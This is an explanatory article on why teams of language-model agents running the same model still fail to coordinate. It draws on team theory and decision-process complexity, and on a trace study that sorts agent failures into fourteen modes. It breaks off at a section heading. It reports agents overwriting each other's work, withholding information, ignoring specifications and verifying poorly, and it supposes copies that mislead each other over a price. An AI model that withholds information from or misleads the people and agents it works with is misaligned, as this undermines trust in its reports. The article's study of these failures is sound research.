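# Coordination failures in multi-agent LLM systems whose agents run the same model

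## The claim that copies of one model need no organization

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini, describes a trial at Anthropic in which sixteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a C compiler and then tried it on the Linux kernel. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so running sixteen of them didn't help.

The sixteen agents were copies of one model, with identical parameters. Since about 2010, several writers on the future of AI have argued that such a group should need far less organizing than a group of people. People need managers, contracts and meetings partly because they want different things and cannot read one another's minds, whereas copies of a single mind would want the same things and think alike. The argument concerns organizational coherence, the degree to which a group acts as if it followed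 one consistent plan towards one set of goals. Present-day teams of language-model agents can be used to test the argument, because in many of them every member runs the same model.

### Agents, contexts and copies

A language model continues a text one word or word fragment at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers, usually many billions, that training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Its context is the text available to it at a given moment: instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier output. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a context and with tools for acting, such as a command line. In Carlini's very simple loop, a short script starts Claude with a prompt that tells it to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of what it is doing and work out what to do next. When the session ends, the script starts another one,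 without limit.

A copy is one running instance of a model. Copies share weights, but each has its own context, which is enough to make them behave differently. Given weights θ and a context c, the model can be written as a probability distribution π_θ(a | c) over possible next actions a. Copy 1 draws its action from π_θ(a | c₁) and copy 2 from π_θ(a | c₂). These distributions can differ because, for example, one copy may have read an error message that the other has not. Even copies with equal contexts may act differently, since the software usually picks each word partly at random. Whatever a copy does then enters its own context, so a small early difference can grow. Conversely, copies with nearly the same context tend to do nearly the same thing, as Carlini's agents did, which is a problem when the job requires them to do different things.

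Agents that run "the same model" can therefore be the same to different degrees. A reader of Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020), an essay on groups of AI systems, listed nine degrees in a comment, from bit-for-bit identity, through agents that branched off from a common memory and agents that share a network but no memory, to systems with different architectures. Carlini's agents belong near the middle, because each session started in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) and the new copy knew nothing about earlier copies' work until it read their files.

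Coordination structure is anything outside the weights that fits the agents' actions together: roles, a division of tasks, channels, shared records, checks, and perhaps a manager. A multi-agent framework is software that supplies some of this structure by assigning roles and controlling which agents communicate and when the work ends. Carlini used very little structure. His agents had no manager and could communicate only through the files of a shared code repository. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file that named it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose again. This was enough while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Compiling the kernel was one giant task, so the claim files did not stop the agents from working on the same thing. The software news site InfoQ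 (2026) describes the overwritten fixes as a major problem of the trial.

Carlini solved the problem with a new test procedure. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compiled only the rest, so that the agents could work on different bugs in different files. This changed what each copy had to work on while leaving the model's weights the same.

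### From copied minds to automated firms

The idea that copying solves coordination is older than language-model agents. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, software models of individual human brains that could do nearly any work a person can. He argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties, so its owners could test those loyalties at length, in staged situations and by inspecting the software directly, and then run as many copies as they liked. Shulman thought such copies could solve collective action problems (cases in which all gain if everyone contributes, but each has a reason to hold back) even without a legal system to constrain them.

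Shulman granted that copies might change their values as their experiences diverged. He proposed that each copy consent to deletion after a short period of work and that a fresh copy of the saved state replace it. His account still includes organizations, namely a military, a bureaucracy and a police force, whose staff are loyal because they are copies.

Resetting a copy removes drift, but it also removes everything the copy has learnt. Carlini's loop has the same problem, because a fresh copy replaces the old one at the end of each session. His agents spent significant time orienting themselves, especially on large projects, and he had them keep extensive notes and progress files for the next copy. Shulman's answer is to save a new snapshot once a copy has learnt what the job requires. That works for one line of work, but it doesn't explain how to combine the lessons of many copies, each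 on a different job, in a single copy.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that copies that adapt to different tasks may be hard to merge, and that the single copy that does best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist for that task. He accepted that creatures with shared values coordinate better, but perhaps not by much, since "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He also accepted that workers copied from one intensely trained emulation would find it easier to agree on values. He thought most of the gains Shulman described were available at low cost through property rights, contracts and trade. Neither he nor Shulman had copied minds to observe, and Hanson's evidence was an analogy with species and human organizations, which share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones.

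Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied the argument to companies run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. In many industries bigger firms are more efficient, but with human staff, coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. At some size these costs cancel the advantage, and firms stop growing. Dai concluded that if all the workers were AGIs intent-aligned to the chief executive, meaning that each tried to do what the executive wanted, almost all internal coordination costs would vanish and companies could grow much larger. On efficiency grounds alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything.

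Dai uses "almost all" to mean the costs "caused by value differences", and much of his argument depends on this definition. His examples include principal-agent problems (an employee's interests depart from the employer's), the expense of monitoring, and trades that fail because one side hides what it knows. His conclusion follows if such costs make up nearly the whole cost of running an organization, but his reasoning supports a much weaker conclusion if a large share comes from elsewhere. Suboptimal equilibria, another item on his list, fit only partly, because parties with identical aims can also get stuck in a poor arrangement, for reasons formalized in game theory. The argument relies on the AGIs being aligned to one person, and copying a single AGI is a convenient way to achieve that.

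Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Dai's post that removing principal-agent problems does not remove problems of unequal information. Dai replied that unequal information creates two separate problems. The first is that people may have a reason to hide what they know. A monopolist cannot simply ask buyers what they would pay, because buyers gain by naming a low figure, whereas copies with the same values could ask one another and get honest answers. The second is the technical problem of moving information from the part of a system that has it to the part that needs it, which Dai thought was much smaller. Shah was not sure. In his experience of large companies, his aims had not conflicted with the company's, but its plan was too large and complex to understand easily. Explaining it in full to everyone might take a great deal of effort even if everyone wanted it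 to succeed.

Dai answered that a firm with fully loyal managers could run its divisions almost as separate companies, under a chief executive who steps in only where joint action is worthwhile. Shah partly agreed and became more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than the others. Dai still had some doubt, mainly because of Hanson's remark about value matching. He had asked Hanson what the other factors were and had received no reply. Divisions with separate accounts and an executive above them are still a coordination structure. Honest answers also help a copy only if it knows that there is something to ask and whom to ask.

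In his 2020 essay, Richard Ngo wrote that a group of general AIs will need structures and norms for collaborating and sharing information, even if its members begin identical. Those norms are part of how the group solves problems. The format of a debate, for instance, can make it better or worse at settling the claims in dispute. Ngo contrasted such a group with a single AGI whose modules fit together tightly because they are trained jointly. Copies of an agent that learnt to work alone have not been trained to work together, and doing so later may be hard because it is unclear which members are responsible for the group's success or failure. Ngo also saw an advantage in a collective, because it could redesign its own structure, which is much easier than redesigning a brain.

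The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives the most sweeping picture in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies write the strategy for every product and review every change to the code, all following a single vision. A central model, "mega-Sundar", continually sends out specialized copies and absorbs what they learn. The result, Patel writes, is "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He labels the essay as loose speculation and is 25% sure that it roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work. He also says that he is not predicting what the next language model will do.

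Patel's copies exchange latent representations, the arrays of numbers inside a network from which it computes its output. The central model can absorb what a copy has learnt through summaries, through such representations or through direct changes to its weights. Current text-based teams can neither merge in this way nor exchange internal states directly. When one copy tells another something, it writes a text, which the other reads in its own context. Many of Patel's copies are also smaller specialized models distilled from a larger one, so his firm does not run on one set of weights throughout.

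In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say the idea of one giant intellect absorbing all cognition is almost certainly wrong. They stress that effective groups have hierarchy, specialization and division of labour.

Company culture is the nearest human parallel, and Patel expects AI firms to copy their culture in a way that human firms cannot. William Ouchi's *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (1980) traced the costs of exchange between people to two sources: goal incongruence, where the parties want different things, and performance ambiguity, where it is hard to tell what each has contributed. Markets handle this by measuring and rewarding each contribution, and bureaucracies by combining supervision with some acceptance of common aims. Clans socialize their members so thoroughly that their goals no longer conflict. A team of copies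 resembles a perfect clan, with training in place of socialization, although it may still be hard to tell which copy did what, and how well. The economist David Kreps argued in 1990 that culture also helps people deal with situations their contracts don't cover, by giving them a focal point, a common idea of what each will expect the others to do. Shared weights might do the same, since a copy can predict what another will do by working out what it would do in the other's place. The prediction will be reliable only if it takes account of what the other has in its context. Copies that start from separate contexts also lack the history that colleagues in a firm often have from watching each other work for years.

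### Three versions of the claim

Behind these writings stand three claims of different strength, and a finding that sinks one of them may leave the others afloat.

The sufficiency version of the claim is that shared weights are enough to make copies act as one organization, with no structure around them. Shulman, Dai and Patel don't go this far. Shulman's copies serve in a bureaucracy, Dai's company has a chief executive, and Patel's has an organization chart with a central model at the top. But anyone who starts twenty copies on one project and expects them to coordinate on their own is relying on the sufficiency version. A fair test begins with a task that a single agent can do when it has all the information, then divides the task or the information among copies without giving them roles or a manager. The sufficiency version gains support if the unstructured group does as well as the single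 agent and adding structure brings no improvement. Failures that disappear when the structure changes but the weights stay the same are evidence against it. The single-agent check is necessary because a team may also fail if the model can't do the task. Carlini's kernel episode is only weak evidence against sufficiency, because it was one project without a comparison group and his new test procedure changed the task itself as well as how it was divided.

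Such failures matter for anyone who applies Patel's conclusion to agents that communicate in text. They do not refute Patel himself, because the firm he forecasts depends on copies that can exchange internal states or merge what they have learnt, and today's teams of agents lack those abilities. To test his forecast, researchers would need copies that have them, and would then measure whether misunderstandings fall to near zero.

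A weaker version of the claim is that a team of copies needs less coordination than a mixed team because its members share weights, so it can work with fewer messages, fewer rules or less supervision. Hanson accepts a limited form of this. A list of failures in same-model teams, however long, can't settle the question because it doesn't show how a mixed team would have done on the same job. A better test would keep the task and the team structure fixed and compare copies of one model with a group of different models of equal ability. Fewer errors or less communication among the copies would support the claim. Equal results, or better results from the mixed team, would count against it. The mixed team could do better if copies share blind spots and miss each other's mistakes. Matching ability is the hard part, since a mixed team may lose simply because one of its members is weaker.

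According to the values-only version, sharing weights removes only conflicts of value. This is Dai's argument without the assumption that such conflicts account for nearly all of the difficulty of coordinating. It predicts that copies will duplicate work, lose information, misread their assignments or stop too early, but will seldom deceive or exploit one another for private gain. MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, is one tool for sorting the records of team runs to test this prediction. If teams of copies also avoided the first four failures, this version would be too cautious.

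The claim could also overestimate how well copies cooperate. A language model takes many of its goals from its context, and one copy can be told to get the highest price for a product while another is told to get the lowest. If they then mislead each other about the price, they are in conflict despite having identical weights, and any harmony in a team of copies would depend as much on its instructions as on its weights.

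## Theory: what identical agents must still coordinate

When all the copies of a model in a group have the same instructions and the same goal, they have no conflicts of interest. Economists began to study groups like this in the 1950s because they are the easiest organizations to analyse. Marschak (1955) called such a group a team in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* and treated it as a first step towards a science of organization. He and Roy Radner later wrote a book, *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972).

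### One payoff, different information

Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may base them on different information. Member i observes yᵢ, some part of the state of the world x, and takes the action aᵢ = δᵢ(yᵢ), where δᵢ is that member's decision rule. All members receive the same payoff u(x, a₁, …, aₙ). The team problem is to choose the rules δ₁, …, δₙ together, before anyone observes anything, to maximize the expected payoff. Each rule may use only what its member knows. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, calls this restriction informational feasibility.

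Arrow works out what the restriction does in a small economy. Several managers each hold a stock of one resource. One unit of product requires one unit of every resource, so the smallest contribution limits output and anything above it is wasted. Each resource also has some value in another use. If the managers knew one another's stocks, each would contribute an amount equal to the smallest stock. But each knows only their own, and Arrow proves that the best rule is then for every manager to contribute their stock up to a common ceiling x* and put the rest to the other use. For example, suppose there are two managers whose stocks are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a unit of the product is worth 1, and a unit of either resource is worth ¼ elsewhere. Arrow's formula gives a ceiling of ½. The average gain from joint production is then 5/48, compared with 8/48 if both managers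 knew both stocks.

These managers never lie or shirk, and they follow the best rule available, yet they lose three eighths of the possible gain. This loss illustrates Hanson's remark that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Someone also has to work out the ceiling. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a central authority that considers what each member is likely to observe, then specifies what messages each should send and what each should do, even though all interests coincide. Copies could do without that authority in Arrow's economy, but so could any competent strangers, because there is normally only one best ceiling and each agent could calculate it from the same probabilities.

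### Decisions over time

Most jobs consist of many decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. The usual model for this is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) defines it for two agents by the parts below. The right-hand column gives illustrative examples.

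| Symbol | Meaning | Two agents writing software |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world, one of which is the start | the code and the true causes of its bugs |
| A₁, A₂ | the actions open to each agent | edits, commands, messages |
| P(s, a₁, a₂, s′) | the probability that actions a₁ and a₂ turn state s into s′ | the chance that two simultaneous edits leave a working program |
| R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) | the reward, a single number for both agents | the rise in the number of tests the program passes |
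| Ω₁, Ω₂ | what each agent can observe | file contents, error messages |
| O(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂) | the probability that agent 1 observes o₁ and agent 2 observes o₂ | which agent gets which error message |
| T | the number of steps | the length of the session |

A local policy maps an agent's observations so far to its next action, and a joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent. Two copies of a language model apply the same local policy, π_θ(a | c), to their own contexts, c₁ and c₂. Sharing weights therefore limits which joint policies are possible but adds nothing to what either agent observes.

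Bernstein and colleagues asked how hard it is to decide whether any joint policy can earn a given total reward. For one agent that sees the whole state, this takes polynomial time, which means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For one agent with a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With two or more agents and fewer steps than states, it is NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a machine could solve in exponential time if it guessed right at every choice. No polynomial-time method can solve every case of this multi-agent problem. If NEXP is larger than ordinary exponential time, as theorists believe but have not proved, the hardest cases take more than exponential time.

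The proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge grid with tiles, with rules about which types of tile can be adjacent. Each agent privately learns one location and names a tile for it. The agents are sure to avoid a penalty only if both answer from a single tiling that obeys every rule. Two copies of the same model would have an advantage, because they would give the same answer for the same location. But their shared tiling might still break the rules, and the hard part is finding one that doesn't.

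According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the jump from PSPACE to NEXP comes from the lack of a common belief state. A single agent can condense its observations into one set of probabilities and plan from that. Two agents with different observations hold different beliefs, so each has to allow for what the other may have seen. A channel that makes all observations public reduces the problem to single-agent planning again. Merely having a channel may not be enough. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that adding communication left the worst-case difficulty unchanged in every class of problem they studied, though they also found useful classes that an algorithm can solve optimally in polynomial time.

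These results concern the best possible policy in the hardest cases, and a software team can do well with a policy far from the best. The results also give no reason to expect copies to do worse than a mixed team, which faces the same planning problem. Much smaller games show more directly what copies can and cannot do.

### Two coins

Two copies of a model each see the flip of a different fair coin. Each must say whether the coins match, and they earn a reward only if both answers are right. A copy that sees heads has learnt nothing about the answer, because the other coin is as likely to show heads as tails. Whatever rule it follows, it will be right half the time, and the pair can't succeed more often than either member does. The pair succeeds half the time if both always answer "match", but only a quarter of the time if each guesses at random independently.

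Copies of one model may well give the same default answer, which would raise their success rate from a quarter to a half, but they cannot do better without messages. If each sends the other one bit reporting its coin as heads or tails, they succeed every time. If only copy 1 reports its coin, copy 2 can work out the answer but copy 1 still has to guess, so the success rate stays at a half.

Dai's distinction between hiding information and moving it applies here. The copies have no reason to hide anything, and two bits are enough to solve the problem, which seems to support his view that the technical problem is small. But in this game it is obvious which fact the other copy needs. An agent whose context runs to thousands of lines must judge which of them matter to a partner whose context it can't see. Arrow calls the choice of what to transmit an important but difficult problem, and expects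 more informative signals to cost more. Messages also take time. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) give the example of two box-pushing robots that cannot push while they communicate. Hidden-profile experiments, in which each member of a group holds a decisive fact that the others lack, test whether language models pass on what matters.

### Equally good conventions

A bit is useful only if sender and receiver give it the same meaning. Copy 1 can send a 1 for heads or for tails, as long as copy 2 reads it the same way. Such a code is a convention, an arbitrary rule that works only if all parties follow it. Arrow's managers could calculate their ceiling because one value was best, but here two codes are equally good, so even perfect calculation leaves them tied.

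People often break such ties by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out, even if it is no better than the alternatives. The economist Thomas Schelling described such choices in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Running the same model can give agents a focal point, but they can rely on it only if the model's preference is strong. If a model chooses code A with probability p and code B with probability 1 − p, two copies choosing independently in the same context agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². With no preference, p is ½ and they agree half the time, which is no better than chance. At p = 0.9 they agree 82% of the time, and at p = 1 they always agree.

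The habit must also hold in both the sender's and the receiver's contexts. The sender decides which signal to use for heads, while the receiver decides what a 1 means. A model could have a firm habit for each decision, and the two habits could still conflict. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem in its Cat and Dog game, where a light may have to stand for one of two animals.

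Hayler and colleagues also distinguish focal points that come from a task's wording from those that come from its rules and payoffs. Suppose two copies must press the same one of ten buttons. Matching on any of nine buttons earns 10, and matching on the tenth earns 9. If the copies choose at random among the nine better buttons, they match one time in nine and earn about 1.1 on average. If both pick the tenth because its payoff is unique, they earn 9. If one of the nine is painted red and both copies choose it, they earn 10. But two options now stand out, and a model that alternates between following the colour and following the payoff will sometimes press a different button from its copy. Telling both copies in their contexts which button to press would remove the difficulty, but that instruction would be coordination structure.

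### Two tasks

Being alike helps copies coordinate on conventions, but it can be a handicap when they have to divide up work. Suppose two copies with identical contexts face two tasks and succeed only if they take different ones. They need symmetry breaking, which means getting agents in identical positions to act differently. If the model follows a fixed rule, both copies take the same task every time. Reasoning about the partner doesn't help, because if one copy expects the other to take task 1 and so takes task 2, the other copy reasons the same way and also takes task 2.

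Copies can sometimes split the tasks by choosing at random. If each of two copies independently takes task 1 with probability q, they end up on different tasks with probability 2q(1 − q), which peaks at ½ when q = ½. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extends this to any even number n of agents, in a game that rewards them only if the first half all choose one action and the second half all choose the other. The best policy that all agents can share earns 2/2ⁿ of what agents with separate policies can earn: a half for two agents, an eighth for four and about 0.2% for ten. The fall is this steep partly because the game fixes which agents must choose alike. If any even split counted, ten agents tossing fair coins would succeed about a quarter of the time.

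If sixteen agents, the number in Carlini's compiler trial, each independently picked one of sixteen separate bugs at random, they would cover every bug about once in 880,000 attempts. They would still get useful work done, because they would cover about ten bugs on average. Carlini's agents did worse on the kernel because they all hit the same bug.

Labels solve the problem completely. If one copy is told that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, the rule "take the task with your number" never fails, because the copies now have different contexts even though their weights are identical. Team theory assumes such labels, since whoever designs the team can give each member a different rule, while copies without labels must all follow the same one.

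Copies could also toss coins again whenever they collide. After ten rounds, the probability that they have separated is 99.9%. This works only if they can see the collision and it does no damage. Carlini's claim files also separated agents, but without randomness.

Copies that adjust to each other simultaneously face a related problem. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a game in which two agents earn 0 if both choose action 0, 2 if they choose differently and −1 if both choose action 1. Suppose both start at 0. Each sees that switching would earn 2 if the other didn't switch, so both switch and earn −1. Kuba and colleagues avoid this in training by letting agents change their policies one after another, in any order, with each taking account of the changes before its own. Two copies that revise a shared plan also need to take turns in this way.

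### Crowding

When two agents each choose between two options with equal probability, they agree with probability (1 + r)/2 and differ with probability (1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation between their choices. This correlation is 0 when the choices are independent and 1 when they are always identical. Anything that raises it helps the agents follow one convention but makes it harder for them to divide tasks.

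In larger groups, correlation makes total demand for a resource less predictable. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the effect for N agents that each decide whether to use something with limited capacity, such as a server. Each agent uses it with probability p, so its own choice has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of total demand is the sum of these N variances plus a covariance of r·p(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents:

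Var(demand) = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

With N = 100 and p = 0.5, average demand is 50. If the agents choose independently, the variance is 25 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 5. At r = 0.1, the variance is 25 × 10.9 = 272.5 and the standard deviation is about 16.5. Adding more agents barely reduces this spread relative to the size of the group. With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation is about 1,580, or nearly 16% of the group, compared with 50, or 0.5%, if they choose independently.

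Running the same weights doesn't by itself make agents' choices correlated. Copies that draw their choices independently from one fixed distribution have r = 0, so Mori and Johnson regard a shared random policy as safe. They see the danger in similar deterministic reasoning about the same recent history. Partly random choices also become correlated if something all the agents read shifts their probabilities together. For example, a daily bulletin that moves every copy's probability to 66% on half the days and 34% on the others gives r = 0.1. If the server can handle 60 users, independent agents overload it on less than 2% of days, compared with more than 40% for agents that react to the bulletin.

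Mori and Johnson conclude that correlation directly raises the risk of overload. That holds in this example but not always, because the formula gives the size of the swings in demand, not how often demand exceeds a particular limit. Suppose 100 agents each use a server with probability 0.2, and the server has room for 20. Independent agents exceed the limit about 44% of the time, usually by a few users. Perfectly correlated agents all use the server together 20% of the time and otherwise not at all, so they exceed the limit less often, but by 80 users each time.

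### What shared weights supply

Radner's definition of a team includes common beliefs. People seldom meet this condition fully, but copies of a model come close because they start with the same priors, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Once they have exchanged their evidence, they should therefore reach much the same conclusions, although differences in the wording or order of their contexts can still lead them to different ones.

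Each copy can also predict its partner well by considering what it would do in the partner's place, so the two may need fewer messages. For example, two copies that have read the same specification may choose the same file format without discussing it. This works only if a copy knows that its partner is a copy and knows the relevant parts of its partner's context. The model must also strongly prefer one option, because a copy that is equally likely to choose either of two options can't predict which one its partner will choose.

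When these conditions hold completely, every copy reads the same brief and all the observations that any copy makes, has its own label, and arrives at the same plan from the brief. Each can then work out the whole plan and carry out its own part, so the team can act as a single agent would. The labels and the public record of observations are still coordination structure, though simple. The labels add almost no overhead, but the record can add a lot, because in a team of sixteen every copy would have to read sixteen times as much as it observed itself.

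Without labels or a public record, shared weights are enough for coordination when every copy should do the same thing or when each copy's context already determines its part. For example, copies that are each given one chapter of a book to translate already know their parts, and their common habits may even lead them to translate recurring terms the same way. But if the meaning of a term in chapter three becomes clear only in chapter nine, the copy translating chapter three needs a message, as the copies with the coins did.

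## Annotated transcripts: how teams of agents fail

In the translation example, the copy on chapter nine has to notice that the copy on chapter three needs its discovery, and then pass it on. Researchers can check whether language-model agents do such things by reading traces, the full records of their messages and tool calls. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the errors into 14 failure modes. They first released their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, in March 2025 and published the final version that October in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

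### The teams and their models

| Framework | Organization | Work in the traces | Models | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | an assembly line of software-company roles, each with written procedures | small programs | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Code Llama 7B | 430 |
| ChatDev | a software company that works in phases, through conversations between two agents at a time | small programs | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Code Llama 7B | 330 |
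| HyperAgent | a Planner that directs a Navigator, an Editor and an Executor | real bugs in Python projects | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 |
| AppWorld | a supervisor with one agent for each app | errands across simulated apps such as email and Spotify | GPT-4o | 30 |
| AG2 (MathChat) | a conversation between a student and an assistant that can run Python | maths problems and multiple-choice questions | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 597 |
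| Magentic-One | an Orchestrator that directs four specialists | questions that require web pages and files | GPT-4o | 195 |
| OpenManus | a hierarchy | small programs | GPT-4o | 30 |

These transcripts show the systems as they were in 2024 and 2025, running models much weaker than those of late 2026. Cemri and colleagues name one model for each batch of traces. In MetaGPT, ChatDev, AppWorld and OpenManus, every agent probably ran that model.

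It is less clear whether all of HyperAgent's agents ran the same model. *HyperAgent* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework in which each role can run a different model, such as a powerful one for the Planner and a cheaper, faster one for the Navigator. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues also used a small Llama model to summarize the other agents' logs for the Planner. Cemri and colleagues list only Claude 3.7 Sonnet for their HyperAgent traces, and it may have filled every role or only some. Magentic-One has five agents, but one of them, the ComputerTerminal, runs code and commands without a language model (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-One*, 2024).

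One of the two participants in MathChat may have been a fixed script rather than a language model. In a trace about ribbon for gift bows, it repeatedly answers the assistant with exactly the same request to keep solving the problem. MathChat supplies 36% of all the traces in the MAST data, so a good part of that data may describe a single model working with a script.

Most of the teams failed more often than they succeeded. Cemri and colleagues report failure rates from 41% to 86.7%, but the benchmarks differ too much to rank the frameworks. Magentic-One completed 38% of the tasks in GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. HyperAgent fixed 25.3% of the 300 real software bugs in SWE-Bench Lite. Phan and colleagues published the same figure before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, so it probably doesn't come from the runs in the MAST data. Cemri and colleagues also break down the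 errors in successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, and the percentages are consistent with 10 successes in 30 runs for ChatDev and 12 in 30 for MetaGPT. In those runs, the teams wrote programs such as Tic-Tac-Toe, chess and Sudoku, which Cemri and colleagues chose because they are fairly easy and many solutions are available online.

Success also depended heavily on the task. ChatDev solved 89.6% of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises, but only 25% of 32 tasks that required a complete program. MathChat solved about 85% of 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of school maths problems with altered wording or numbers.

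### From transcripts to a taxonomy

Six experts began with 150 traces from five of the frameworks: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld and AG2. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build categories from the material instead of starting with a list. They first attached a short description to each failure they noticed, a step called open coding. They then compared these descriptions across traces and systems, wrote notes on them, and grouped them into defined failure modes. They stopped when they found no new kinds of failure in further traces.

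Each expert spent more than 20 hours annotating the traces, which average over 15,000 lines of text. If the experts divided the traces among themselves, each trace got a little under an hour, which isn't enough to read every line closely.

Next, Cemri and colleagues tested whether different people would apply the definitions the same way. In each of three rounds, three annotators independently labelled five randomly chosen traces, then met to resolve their disagreements. Between rounds they reworded definitions and added, removed or merged failure modes. The meetings took about ten hours in total.

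They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If two annotators agree on a share pₒ of their decisions and would agree on a share pₑ by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces. Suppose two annotators each mark a mode as present in 10% of traces, at random. They will agree on about 82% of traces (0.9² + 0.1²), mostly because both leave the mode unmarked. If two annotators who mark at the same rate, but not at random, agree on 94% of traces, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67.

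In the April 2025 version of the paper, kappa was a poor 0.24 in the first round, then 0.92 and 0.84 in the next two. The final version gives the average for the later rounds, 0.88. These annotators had helped rewrite the definitions, so their agreement doesn't show how well a newcomer would apply them. In another test, human annotators kept the definitions unchanged and reached a kappa of 0.79 on traces from OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems that weren't used to build the taxonomy.

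Cemri and colleagues used an LLM annotator to label the full collection. They gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions, a trace and some examples that people had already labelled. On held-out traces, its agreement with the experts reached a kappa of 0.77, against 0.58 without the examples. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the failures it reported. It cost about $1.80 a trace. Other language models might label some traces differently, since *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that LLM judges can disagree on the finer causes of a failure.

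Cemri and colleagues have since worked with IBM Research to apply MAST to agents that handle IT incidents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a different taxonomy for agents that keep separate private records, because some MAST failure modes apply only when agents share a process.

### The fourteen modes

| Category | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
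| System design | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned duties and may act like another agent | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats a finished step | 15.7% |
| System design | Loss of conversation history | An agent returns to an earlier state as if recent messages did not exist | 2.8% |
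| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognize that the work should end | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason and may lose progress | 2.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead with unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | The work drifts away from its objective | 7.4% |
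| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | An agent doesn't share something that could affect another's decision | 0.85% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told or advised it | 1.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action doesn't follow from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The work ends before the agents have met its objectives or exchanged what they need | 6.2% |
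| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | The agents omit all or part of a proper check | 8.2% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | The agents make a check but fail to validate the result properly | 9.1% |

In the final version, Cemri and colleagues put 44.2% of failures under system design, 32.3% under inter-agent misalignment and 23.5% under task verification. The April 2025 version had 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. The shares for the 14 types of failure add up to 100%, so each is a percentage of all the failures that o1 marked, not the percentage of traces with that failure.

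One trace can contain several failures. MathChat traces averaged 2.2 failures on school maths and 3.1 on olympiad problems. The percentages for the 60 ChatDev and MetaGPT runs imply an average of about one failure even in successful runs, compared with 1.3 in unsuccessful ones.

Classifying a failure as a system design problem is partly a judgement about its cause. When someone asked ChatDev for a Wordle game with a new five-letter word each day, it wrote a program that used a fixed list of words. It did so again after the request explicitly ruled out a fixed list. Cemri and colleagues accept that such errors can come from the model or from vague instructions, but they argue that a well-designed team should interpret a brief request correctly. One could instead attribute the second failure to the model, because the instruction was clear by then.

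None of the 14 modes involves an agent deceiving another for its own advantage. This is weak support for the values-only version of the claim, in which shared weights remove only conflicts of value, because the agents in these tasks had nothing to gain at each other's expense.

### Leaving the assigned role

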